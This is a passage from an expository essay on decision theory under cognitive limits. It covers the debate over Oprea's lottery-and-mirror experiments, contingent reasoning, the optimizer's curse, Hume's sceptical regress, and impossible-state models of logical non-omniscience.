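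Subjects lost very little money by relying on a rough impression. Suppose a subject values the $2.50 mirror at $6.50, on a list of sure amounts from $1 to $25. She wrongly takes the mirror over $3, $4, $5 and $6, and loses 50 cents, $1.50, $2.50 or $3.50 if one of those rows is paid. Her average loss over the 25 rows is 32 cents. Oprea paid out on one row of one list, and only to one subject in five, so errors of this size on every list would cost her about 6 cents on average for the whole session. In a treatment with 113 university students, more training and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was substantially weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. In that treatment, the pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

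### Confusion or complexity

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, reanalysed Oprea's data and blamed the results on a confusing design. Before the valuations, subjects answered four multiple-choice questions about 50 boxes containing $16 and 50 containing nothing. One question, for example, asked the chance of receiving $16 from the mirror, which is 0% because the mirror pays $8 for certain. Three quarters of the subjects made at least one error on the lottery or mirror questions. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, but that of the lotteries still followed prospect theory.

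Simonsohn, writing on the blog Data Colada, gives further evidence that Oprea's subjects were confused. About 21% of them gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing 10% of $25 more than 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who answered every training question correctly, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations.

He also argues that careless answers alone could produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose four subjects in five value every mirror correctly, and the fifth picks an amount between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the average valuation of the $2.50 mirror rises to $4.50 and that of the $22.50 mirror falls to $20.50. The group seems to overvalue the $2.50 mirror and undervalue the $22.50 mirror, although nobody has that tendency. The median valuations stay correct, which is why the critics preferred medians.

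Oprea (2025) objects to this choice of statistic in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*. Among the subjects with no training errors, the *average* valuation of the mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, in every task that tests for it. About three quarters of individual deviations are in that direction, for both mirrors and lotteries. He adds that the training questions were meant to remove confusion and did so. Subjects could guess as often as they liked but had to correct each error before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% of subjects consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries.

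Oprea's defence of his training is fairly convincing, and discarding everyone who made a single error seems too strict. But the averages do not resolve the objection about guessing. On a scale from $0 to $25, a random guess is too high 90% of the time for the $2.50 mirror and 75% of the time for the $6.25 mirror. For the $22.50 and $18.75 mirrors, it is too low 90% and 75% of the time, respectively. Pure guessing would therefore put about 82% of the errors on these tasks in the direction prospect theory predicts, which is no less than Oprea found.

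Oprea puts more weight on the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, which remains when he excludes everyone who made an error in training. Guessing could also explain this correlation if the same people guess in both tasks. The critics make that argument in the revised comment that Wu (2025) announced in July in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

A simpler choice between two options can help, because guesses then push the results towards an even split. Wu ran a new experiment with such choices. Simonsohn reports that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. An earlier follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider, which Oprea cites, found that choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries, so the outcome may depend on details of the design.

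The evidence still shows that many people misjudge the value of a riskless sum when they have to work it out from its parts, and that their errors can look like a preference about risk. Simonsohn and Oprea agree that measurement error can be mistaken for such a preference and that earlier researchers paid it too little attention. They disagree about how much measurement error earlier studies contained, and a sample with so many incoherent answers is a poor guide to the amount. The stronger conclusion, that mistakes account for much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes, therefore remains unproven. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies that he rejected prospect theory. He regards it as a description of behaviour whose cause has long been in doubt.

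### Uncertainty as a source of mistakes

Oprea's most careful subjects departed from average payouts more often in lotteries than in mirrors. This may reflect a real preference about risk, but they may also have found the lotteries harder to think about. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, tested whether uncertainty itself causes mistakes. *Contingent reasoning* means working out what each option would yield in each possible state and then combining the results, as expected utility theory requires.

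They used a problem in which a buyer makes an offer for a firm without knowing its value. Suppose the firm is equally likely to be worth £20 or £100 to its owner, who accepts any offer that covers this value, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. An offer of £20 buys only the £20 firm, for a profit of £10, so it earns £5 on average. An offer of £100 always succeeds, but it earns £50 on the £100 firm and loses £70 on the £20 firm, an average loss of £10. An offer of £60 loses even more, £15 on average, because it buys only the £20 firm and overpays for it.

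The earlier working paper *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties* describes the deterministic version, which has one firm of each value and sends the buyer's offer to both. With the figures above, an offer of £20 now earns £10 for certain, an offer of £100 loses £20, and an offer of £60 loses £30. These amounts are twice the previous averages, so £20 is still the best offer and the calculation is almost the same.

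Removing the uncertainty made overbidding 20 percentage points less common, according to Oprea's account of the paper. The offers listed in Martínez-Marquina and colleagues' online appendix show where the improvement came from.

| Offer | Uncertain value | Both firms for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1% | 4% |
| Exactly the low value (best) | 43% | 54% |
| Most other offers between the two values | 15% | 9% |
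| Exactly the high value | 21% | 17% |

In the last ten rounds, the shares making the best offer were 43% and 56%, so practice did not close the gap.

These errors are systematic. Hardly anyone offered too little, and random slips would hardly explain the cluster of offers at exactly the high value. Buyers who made those offers seem to have worked out how to get the high-value firm without allowing for what they would then pay for the low-value one. Even when nothing was uncertain, nearly half of the offers were not the best available, so uncertainty explains only part of the difficulty.

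Uncertainty had a smaller effect in a second task, where subjects divided lottery tickets between two possible events. Someone who knows that one event has a 70% chance should put all her tickets on it and win 70% of the time. Many people instead divide the tickets 70 to 30, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Oprea reports that this mistake was about 8 percentage points more common when a random event determined the payoff than when subjects received the average value of their bets. Uncertainty thus adds more difficulty to some problems than to others, so one cannot subtract a standard amount from every lottery valuation and attribute the rest to taste.

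Other changes of presentation also affect choices. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, studied problems in which a subject's choice affects her payoff only in some states. Under Savage's Sure Thing Principle, directing her attention to just those states should not change her choice. They found that it did, and that this effect accounted for a large part of several classic anomalies, including overbidding in auctions. A subject who changes her choice in this way probably has no stable taste for her earlier one. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, model such errors as failures to see what one claim implies about another.

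### Equivalent auctions and obvious strategies

In a *second-price auction*, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values the object at £50 should bid £50, whatever she expects others to bid. If she bids £60 and the best rival bid is £55, she wins but pays £5 more than the object is worth to her. If she bids £40 and the best rival bid is £45, she misses a gain of £5. If no rival bid falls between £50 and her bid, the outcome is the same as if she had bid £50.

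In an *ascending-clock auction*, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and she pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. A bidder who values the item at £50 does best by staying in until the price reaches £50. Choosing when to drop out is equivalent to choosing a bid in a second-price sealed-bid auction, so a perfect reasoner would do equally well in both. But Kagel and colleagues found in 1987 that laboratory subjects follow the best strategy substantially more often in the clock auction.

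Li (2017) offers an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, wherever a player could first deviate from it, the best possible result of deviating is no better than the worst possible result of following it. A mechanism (a set of rules, such as those of an auction) is *obviously strategy-proof* if it has an equilibrium in which everyone follows an obviously dominant strategy.

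The clock auction passes this test. When the price is £30, the bidder gets nothing by dropping out, and at worst nothing by staying in until £50. Once the price reaches £50, she can't do better by staying in than by leaving with nothing. The sealed-bid auction fails the test because a bid of £50 can at worst win nothing, while a bid of £60 can at best win the object for, say, £5, a gain of £45. A bid of £50 would also have won it for £5, but to notice this she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a cognitively limited agent, in a sense he defines, can recognise it as dominant.

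Later evidence casts doubt on this explanation. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's experiment with intermediate versions of the auction, which let them change its features separately. Schweighofer-Kodritsch reports in *Obviousness around the clock* that letting people bid as the price rises, the feature that makes the best strategy obvious in Li's sense, had no significant effect. Changes in the feedback bidders received had highly significant effects, although feedback plays no role in Li's theory. Presenting the auction differently therefore does reduce mistakes, but there is only limited support for obviousness as the reason.

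People also make mistakes when more is at stake than in a laboratory. In the United States, the National Resident Matching Program assigns new doctors to hospital jobs using rankings that applicants and hospitals submit. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), an applicant's chance of being able to gain by misreporting her preferences is about 1 in 10,000, and the programme prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order. Yet 17% of applicants in one survey said they had not. When researchers ran the same procedure as a paid experiment with medical students who had recently been through it, 23% submitted untruthful rankings.

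An untruthful ranking may do no harm if the applicant would have received the same job anyway, and a survey cannot show how often applicants miss out on a better job because of one. Some university applicants make a clearer mistake by ranking a course without a scholarship above the same course with one. An applicant who does this loses the scholarship if she qualifies for both.

### Awareness of one's own imprecision

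The agent who knows that she gets three in ten multiplications wrong can protect herself by taking the £40. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) investigated whether people have this kind of self-knowledge. They define *cognitive uncertainty* as a person's uncertainty about which decision would maximise her expected utility, and measured it in experiments on risky choices, beliefs and economic forecasts. The more uncertain people were, the less their answers varied with the objective probabilities and the closer they stayed to an intermediate option.

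In a simple version of this behaviour, a person takes a weighted average of the true probability and a default of 50%. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, she treats a 10% chance as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18% and a 90% chance as 82%. If she multiplies these figures by $25, she values the two chances at $4.50 and $20.50. These match the average valuations in the group where one person in five guessed at random.

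A few people who make large random errors can produce the same average as many who make the same small systematic one, but the median would be $2.50 in the first case and $4.50 in the second. Oprea's most careful subjects had correct median valuations of mirrors, so their errors look more like the first case. His other subjects had median errors in the direction of prospect theory, which suggests that more than a minority of them shared the bias.

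Moving the default is another way to test for systematic shading. In the 2019 version of their paper, Enke and Graeber manipulated people's cognitive uncertainty and the location of the default, and they report that the results support a causal role for cognitive uncertainty in beliefs and choices. Presentation therefore matters too, because a more complex version of a problem can make people less sure of their answers and pull them further towards the middle.

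Shading towards a default can be a sensible response to random error, because someone whose estimates are noisy will often get closer to the truth by moving an extreme estimate part of the way towards a typical value. This adjustment biases her answers in a predictable direction. Several of the models that Oprea discusses derive the fourfold pattern in this way, and they apply to mirrors as well as lotteries because they do not rely on any attitude to risk.

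After the experiment, Oprea also asked his subjects how likely it was that their choices had not been the best available. Those who thought this more likely showed stronger anomalies with both mirrors and lotteries. They could apparently sense that their valuations were unreliable, but they still did not find the correct ones.

Reported uncertainty can reflect more than poor calculation. In a later note, Enke and Graeber list uncertainty about one's own preferences among its possible sources. They say they are not fully certain what share of their own savings to hold in equities, given the trade-off between return and risk. A person could do every sum correctly and still be unsure of that share because she does not know how much risk she is willing to bear.

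## Doubt about one's own calculations

Oprea's subjects apparently sensed that their answers were unreliable. Someone who also knows how often she makes mistakes can adjust her confidence in her results accordingly. If she gets one multiplication in ten wrong, a credence of 0.9 in her latest answer seems about right. David Hume argued in 1739 that everyone has to make this adjustment, including in mathematics, and that a reasoner who starts adjusting has no good reason to stop until she believes nothing at all.

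### Hume's regress

The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume infers that a reasoner must judge each new result in light of her record of correct and mistaken reasoning. This gives her only a probability that the result is correct, which is higher for simple questions than for intricate ones.

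Hume draws his evidence from how careful people behave. A mathematician does not fully trust a proof he has just found. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows further when his friends approve, and is highest when scholars generally accept it. Merchants with long accounts structure their books to make the totals more trustworthy than the accountant's skill alone would make them.

Someone might accept this for long sums and still insist that she is certain that 2 + 3 = 5. Hume replies that a long addition is a series of additions of two numbers, so if each of those were certain, the total would be too. The reply has a gap, because a person can also lose her place between steps, which cannot happen in a single addition. But it is hard to say how long a sum must be before certainty gives way to probability. The doubt about one step may also be tiny. Someone who slips once in a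 million steps can still be 99.999% confident of a sum that takes ten.

So far this fits the execution formula, which also treats the reasoner's error rate as a fact she learns from experience. But Hume adds that her estimate that she errs one time in ten is itself fallible. She must allow for the chance that it is mistaken, which weakens her confidence again. The same applies to her judgment about that chance, and so on without end. Hume argues that no finite quantity can survive infinitely many reductions, so the result is "at last a total extinction of belief and evidence".

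Hume did not think anyone could accept this conclusion. He thought that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that after one or two rounds the reflections become too strained to influence us. He used the regress to support his theory that belief is closer to feeling than to thought. If belief were purely a matter of reasoning, the regress would destroy it, but belief survives. This argument works only if the regress is good reasoning, which many readers have denied. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, the philosopher David Stove counted the regress among the worst arguments ever to take in a man of genius.

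One mathematical mistake is to assume that an endless series of doubts must reduce a reasoner's credence to zero. If she starts from certainty and the first doubt lowers her credence by a fraction e₁, the second by a fraction e₂ of what remains, and so on, she ends up with the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)…, which need not be zero.

| Successive doubts | Credence after 10 doubts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
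| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, … | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1/10, 1/11, 1/12, … | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, … | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, … | 0.89 | 0.89 |

As long as no single doubt equals 1, the product stays above zero exactly when the doubts add up to a finite number. The doubts in the second row shrink, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The product is also never less than 1 minus the sum of the doubts. In the third row, the doubts add up to 0.2, so her credence cannot fall below 0.8.

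A defender of Hume can ask why the doubts should shrink fast, since judging one's own judgment is no easier than doing arithmetic. But it is usually wrong to multiply the probabilities, because the product counts her answer as false whenever any of her reflections is mistaken. If she is wrong to put her error rate at 0.1, the true rate might be 0.05 or 0.15. If she thinks these equally likely, her credence in the answer should still be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.9. And if she remembers that her marks come from an unusually noisy classroom, she may give even odds to 0.1 and 0.04, which raises her credence to 0.93. If the doubts stay large, the probability that her answer and all her reflections on it are correct does tend to zero, but her credence in the answer can still be 0.9.

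Roush, Allen and Herbert argue in *Skepticism about Reasoning* that a doubt about a doubt should restore some of the original confidence, so a reasoner's credence may alternately fall and rise. If each reflection reverses a tenth of the previous change, her credence goes from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.91 and 0.909, and converges to 10/11.

An agent who learns that she is overconfident at every level should lower her credence more than once, but because of that evidence, not merely because she could reflect again. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican notes that many have recently defended the regress against the objection that reflection need not lower probability. He objects instead that reason does not oblige anyone to keep reflecting. If he is right, an agent who has counted her past mistakes can correct her credence once and leave it there until she has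 a specific reason to distrust the correction.

### When the calculated risk is tiny

A single correction can still make an enormous difference if the calculated probability is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the claim that the catastrophe occurs and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only the probability of X *given* A, written P(X | A), because an argument cannot fully allow for its own failure. The probability that matters for a decision is

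P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from one to about a thousand.

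More careful work within the same argument hardly helps. If the report's figure fell to one in a trillion, or even to zero, the total probability of catastrophe would still be about one in a million. A second, independent argument does help, since both would have to fail. The situation is therefore not hopeless, even though no argument is beyond doubt.

How likely is a flaw? Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They regard the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, because a paper can contain one without anybody noticing. For a closer estimate they split soundness into three parts, an adequate theory T, an adequate model M and correct calculations C:

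P(A) = P(T) · P(M | T) · P(C).

For an asteroid, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics, the model might be a description of the asteroid's position and speed plus a choice of which planets to include, and the calculation might be the arithmetic that leads from these to a probability of impact. The last factor is not conditional on the other two because the chance of an arithmetic mistake is assumed not to depend on whether the theory or model is any good.

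Calculation errors are common even where lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues estimate from studies of hospital drug charts that 1–2% of doses are wrong, and they suggest that each simple calculation in a risk assessment has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. With ten such calculations, P(C) is about 0.99. Even if the theory has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate and the model only 1 in 1,000, the total chance of a flaw is about 1.1%. The risk in the example then rises to about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from possible arithmetic errors.

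Doubt about an argument could also lower a probability, as the discussion of Hume showed. But when the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt raises it. For the same reason, doubt lowers a figure very close to 1. Ordinary probabilities barely change, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. A change of one in a million matters little when the danger is a house fire.

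The formula's weak point is P(X | not A). If this is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total is only two in a billion. Someone who has found no flaw in an argument has little idea what to believe if there is one, yet the final figure depends almost entirely on her guess. She may have other evidence. For instance, if astronomers have miscalculated one asteroid's path, the general frequency of impacts is still a reasonable guide. Without such evidence, the formula is more useful for showing that a tiny figure is unreliable than for replacing it.

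### The optimizer's curse

An agent who chooses the option with the highest estimated value will also tend to overestimate that option, even if her estimates are correct on average. Suppose that ten options are each worth £100, and her estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £20. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so she will expect, on average, about £131 from an option worth £100.

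Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the disappointment can be substantial. It arises because an option is more likely to rank first if she has overestimated it. With equally good options and errors of £20, the disappointment grows with the number of options.

| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | £0 | £11 | £17 | £31 | £50 |

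If the options really are equal, it doesn't matter which she takes. But if she could have had a sure £115 instead, she will usually turn it down for an option she believes is worth more, and lose £15. The same thing happens when she compares strategies by their estimated expected utility, because she may judge each strategy correctly on average and still overrate the one she adopts.

Real differences between the options reduce the curse, because the option she picks is then more likely to be the best one. If three options have true values one standard deviation (here £20) apart, she picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates her choice by about £11. If they are £40 apart, she picks the best one 92% of the time and overrates it by about £4. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. A reader had found a mistake in their original simulation,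 which gave about £4 instead of £11 in the first case.

Errors that the estimates share don't add to the curse. If she overestimates every option by £20 because of one false assumption, she will be £20 too optimistic whichever one she picks, and comparing more options won't make this worse. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the £31 falls to about £22.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before relying on them. In the simplest version, the true values of options of this sort follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and her errors have standard deviation σ. She then moves each estimate towards the mean:

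corrected value = m + k · (estimate − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If m is £100 and both τ and σ are £20, k is one half and an estimate of £140 becomes £120. If the options are all equally good, τ and k are zero and every estimate becomes £100. The corrected value is what she should expect an option to be worth given her estimate of it. This remains true however many other options she has looked at, so if she chooses the option with the highest corrected value, it will not on average be worth less than she expects.

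The correction can also change her choice. Suppose she estimates a second option at £130, but she knows it well and the standard deviation of her error is only £5. Its k is then about 0.94 and its corrected value about £128. She should prefer it to the option she estimated at £140.

To use the formula, she has to know how good such options usually are, how much they vary and how large her errors tend to be. She can get some of this from the estimates themselves, since their variance is τ² + σ² on average. If her errors have a standard deviation of £20 and the estimates are no more spread out than that, the options may not differ in value at all. But ten estimates give only a rough idea of the spread, and she still needs to know σ. If she is overconfident and underestimates σ, she will remove only part of the curse. For example, if she thinks her errors have a standard deviation of £10 when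 it is £20, she will correct the £140 estimate to £132 instead of £120.

### Certainty about theorems

All these corrections involve giving some credence to the possibility that a calculation is wrong. A coherent agent cannot do this once she knows exactly what the calculation is, because whether it is right is then a matter of logic and mathematics. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that this is a problem for coherence itself. Suppose an agent has proved a fairly complex theorem T and checked the proof several times. Let M be the claim that her belief in T is false and results from a cognitive mistake.

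1. T is a logical truth, so coherence requires her to have credence 1 in it.
2. She knows that she sometimes makes mistakes in proofs, so her evidence requires her to have some credence in M, however small.
3. M entails that T is false, so her credence in "not T" should be at least as high as her credence in M.
4. Her credence in T should therefore be below 1, which contradicts the first step.

Christensen says he should not bet his house against a nickel that such a proof is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is favourable only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in six million, and nobody who has done everyday arithmetic can claim to be that reliable.

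Christensen argues that this agent would be *less* rational if she were certain of T, even though she could be certain of it. His objection differs from the usual complaint about coherence, which is that people cannot achieve it.

She also cannot confine the incoherence to her beliefs about logic. Suppose she has credence 0.01 in "not T" and 0.3 in rain tomorrow. Any credence she then assigns to "not T, or it will rain" breaks a law of probability. Since T is a logical truth, this claim is equivalent to "it will rain", so her credence in it should be 0.3. But "not T" is a contradiction and so logically incompatible with rain, which means that her credence in the claim should also be the sum of the other two, 0.31.

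One could deny the second step on the grounds that her proof of T also proves that M is false, which lets her dismiss M. Christensen replies with a story about a friend who has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of drinkers prone to reasoning errors they do not notice, and the other 1% are immune. Suppose she learns this after drinking the coffee and finishing her proof. She may be immune and her proof flawless, but it would be absurd for her to conclude this from the proof. If a proof cannot remove a doubt this strong, it is hard to see why it should entirely remove a weaker one.

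Even an ideal agent who never makes mistakes could have reason to doubt T, because flawless reasoning does not bring knowledge that one's reasoning is flawless. Whether it is flawless is an empirical matter, and even a perfect record is compatible with a mistake today. Suppose an ideal agent is only moderately confident of her ability to recognise theorems, yet is certain of each of 10,000 theorems she has proved. She would have to believe that she had got 10,000 in a row right, perhaps by extraordinary luck. She could not treat this run as evidence of her ability, any more than a driver can test her fuel gauge by reading the fuel level from it. She could, however, use independent evidence. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, someone whose proofs keep arriving at conclusions she already knew to be true can reasonably infer that she is good at such proofs.

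### Ideal and ordinary standards

Christensen traces the problem to a conflict between three ideals. A person's credences should respect logic, they should fit her evidence, and her confidence in a claim should reflect how reliable she thinks her reasoning about it was. In the theorem case, she cannot satisfy all three. He keeps coherence as an ideal but lets the other two limit it, much as scientists value simple theories but accept a more complicated one that fits the data better. The conflict gives epistemology a version of Murphy's law, because if she may have made a mistake about T, her belief must fall short of at least one of these ideals.

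In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper objects that these requirements would be logically impossible to meet together. A wishful thinker fails because he thinks badly and could in principle do better, but the agent who learns of the drug could not meet all three requirements however well she thought. Skipper also points out that a conflict between ideals does not by itself determine which should give way, although in this case it clearly seems to be certainty about T. If Christensen adds that logic gives way to evidence here, his position becomes hard to distinguish from the view that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience.

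Declan Smithies gives a different reply in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015). He argues that ordinary standards of rationality allow for human limits, while ideal standards do not. A person who doubts her proof can meet the ordinary standards, but any uncertainty about logic falls short of the ideal.

The philosopher Richard Foley objected that if knowing all of logic is an ideal, knowing all the empirical facts should be one too, and nobody thinks ignorance of those is irrational. Smithies answers by imagining a demon who deceives people. If the demon makes a person see things that aren't there, she is mistaken but can still be fully rational, whereas if it makes contradictions seem true to her, it has damaged her rationality. This answer is fairly persuasive for glaring contradictions but less so for a theorem with a hundred-page proof, where ignorance seems much more like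 ignorance of a distant fact.

Smithies holds that a logical truth itself justifies believing it, and that evidence of having taken a drug only prevents a fallible person from using this justification. It would not prevent an ideal agent, who could therefore think that her proof was probably flawed and still be certain of T. Skipper finds this irrational, because the agent would have to regard herself as very lucky to have reached a truth through a bad proof, and luckier still if this happened repeatedly. Beliefs that conflict with one's own view of what one should believe are called *akratic*. Christensen has since become more tolerant of them, and in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* he says there are good reasons to doubt principles that forbid them.

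Separating the standards explains how a person can be reasonable without being coherent, but not how confident she should be. A coherent agent's credence in T is 1 given any evidence, including evidence of having taken the drug, so the ideal cannot be used to work out how far that evidence should lower the person's confidence. The person could instead go by her record, treating "the sentence I seem to have proved is true" as an ordinary empirical claim. Christensen doubts that this is enough. He imagines Cherry, who reasons flawlessly, and Kelly, who blunders. They reach the same conclusion with equal confidence, and neither has more reason than the other to doubt herself. Their records would support the same credence, but Cherry's belief seems more rational than Kelly's.

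Skipper tentatively suggests that logic constrains how people should reason but places no substantial constraint on the credences they end up with. This would explain the difference between Cherry and Kelly, since only Kelly reasoned badly. It would also allow the doubt about T and the corrections for possible mistakes. But expected utility theory multiplies credences by utilities, and if logic hardly constrains those credences, something else has to rule out being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

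## Impossible states and subjective expected utility

Someone who is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny must give some credence to a day that is sunny and windy but not sunny. Standard theory excludes such a day from its states. If this impossible state were included, her credences could add up to 1 over all the states, and she could use them to weigh outcomes. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended impossible states in 1975. Lipman later built a theory of choice on them, in which the agent's preferences determine which ones to include.

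### Hintikka's dilemma

In 1962 Hintikka proposed that a person knows a claim if it is true in every situation she cannot rule out. When she sees rain through the window, for example, she can rule out the dry situations. But this makes her logically omniscient if every situation obeys the laws of logic. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) examines two ways Hintikka tried to deal with this problem.

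Hintikka first answered that the analysis describes what a person cannot defensibly deny knowing. If an argument she would accept shows that q follows from what she says she knows, she cannot reasonably keep saying that she doesn't know whether q is true. Jago objects that some sentences are too long for anyone to read, and that some people reject rules of classical logic and so would not accept every valid argument. If Hintikka drops the requirement that she would accept the argument, he is left saying that, because q follows, she is open to criticism for not knowing it, which is what he was trying to justify.

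By 1975 Hintikka had changed his approach. He set out four claims that cannot all be true:

1. A person knows a claim exactly when it is true in every state that is possible for all she knows.
2. People sometimes know one claim without knowing another that follows from it.
3. A claim is logically true exactly when it is true in every logically possible state.
4. Every state that is possible for all a person knows is logically possible.

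The second claim is hard to deny, since mathematicians learned something when they first saw a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hintikka rejected the fourth claim and allowed inconsistent states so that he could describe people who miss some consequences of what they know.

Hintikka allowed only those impossible states whose inconsistency is too subtle for a competent logician to notice. He described them by comparing the evaluation of a sentence to drawing people from an urn. To test "everyone has a friend", one player draws a person and another has to draw a friend of that person. In a possible state the urn always has the same contents, but in an impossible one they may change between draws. Suppose the urn holds Ann and Bob, Bob is the only plumber, and he is unavailable at the third draw. "There is a plumber" is true, because a player can draw Bob first. "For any x and any y, there is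 a z who is a plumber" is false, because z is drawn third. The two sentences are logically equivalent, so the state is inconsistent, but someone who never thinks more than two draws ahead would not notice.

The number of draws a person can think through measures only part of her logical competence. The changing urn affects only words such as "all" and "some", while "and", "or" and "not" work normally, so a person with these states is still certain of every tautology, however long its truth table. Hintikka's states also don't cover the agent who thinks 91 is prime, because her mistake is easy to notice.

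### Three objections to a longer list of states

Lipman gives three reasons not to apply Hintikka's idea to decisions by just adding contradictory states to Savage's theory and leaving the rest as it is.

Adding impossible states greatly increases the number of acts, or assignments of outcomes to states, that the agent has to compare. If the only question is what the digits of √2 are, there is one possible state, and an act that pays money is a single amount. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, and for all she knows each could be anything, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, so an act is a list of at least 100,000 amounts. (If each state settles all the digits at once, there are 10 to the power of 10,000 states.) Savage's axioms then require her to have well-behaved preferences over all these lists. It would be odd to model a weaker reasoner by giving her a much harder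 task.

It is also unclear which contradictory states to add. Suppose a box contains 200 × 1 dollars, and the agent understands multiplication but fails to see that this is $200. The model must then include a state in which multiplication works as usual but 200 × 1 is not 200. An ordinary state, such as one in which it rains tomorrow, may also never occur, but one can describe it without contradiction.

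The last objection involves three envelopes: a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. Savage's method would require an agent to have sensible preferences even given this information. An agent who learned it and always preferred the fuller envelope would swap c for b, b for a, and a for c. Each swap would look like a $10 gain, but she would end up with the envelope she started with.

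### States derived from preferences

Lipman avoids these problems by having the agent compare acts defined only on possible states and receive only consistent information. The theorist adds impossible states afterwards, to describe the agent's preferences.

Standard theory treats a piece of information as the set of states it leaves open, so logically equivalent pieces of information are identical. Lipman instead starts with pieces of information as points with no internal structure, which can be thought of as sentences, and lets the theorist specify which sets of them are consistent. A state is then a consistent set that would become inconsistent if anything were added to it.

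The example is again a number in a sealed envelope. There are six sentences about it: "It is a multiple of 7", "It is a multiple of 13", "It is a multiple of 91", and their negations. There are four possible states.

| State | Multiple of 7 | Multiple of 13 | Multiple of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |

For each consistent set of information I, the agent has a preference ranking of the acts. This is the ranking she has after receiving I and doing whatever thinking she is going to do about it. She doesn't have to know the ranking in advance.

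Being a multiple of 91 is logically equivalent to being a multiple of both 7 and 13, so learning either fact about the number leaves only state 1. She can take either £60 or a bet that pays £100 in state 1 and nothing in the others. She takes the bet if she learns that the number is a multiple of 91, but takes the £60 if she learns that it is a multiple of 7 and of 13, because she does not see that such a number must be a multiple of 91. No credences over the four states can account for both choices.

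Adding a fifth state, in which the number is a multiple of 7 and of 13 but not of 91, can explain her choices. The first message, "It is a multiple of 91", rules out this state, but the second does not. Suppose she thinks this state is as likely as state 1 and expects the bet to pay nothing in it. The bet is then worth £100 to her after the first message and £50 after the second, so both of her choices maximise expected utility.

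Lipman's theorems say when this works in general. He says that the agent *recognises* I and I′ as equivalent, written I ≈ I′, if they are logically equivalent and she has the same preferences given either. I tells her at least as much as I′, written I ≥* I′, if I ≈ I′ or I ≈ I ∪ I′. In the second case, adding I′ to I makes no difference to her. He calls her preferences *consistent* if they meet two conditions:

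1. If I ≥* I′ and I′ ≥* I″, then I ≥* I″.
2. I ≥* I′ exactly when I ≥* {φ} for every single piece of information φ in I′.

One theorem then states that her preferences are consistent if and only if there is an enlarged set of states S*, containing all of S, such that

I ≈ I′ if and only if S*(I) = S*(I′).

In other words, two sets of information rule out the same states in S* exactly when she treats them as equivalent.

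A further theorem adds expected utility. It provides a utility function u, a probability measure μ on S*, and a function h that extends each act to the impossible states by giving it an outcome there. In possible states, h(f) has the same outcome as f. For any acts f and g,
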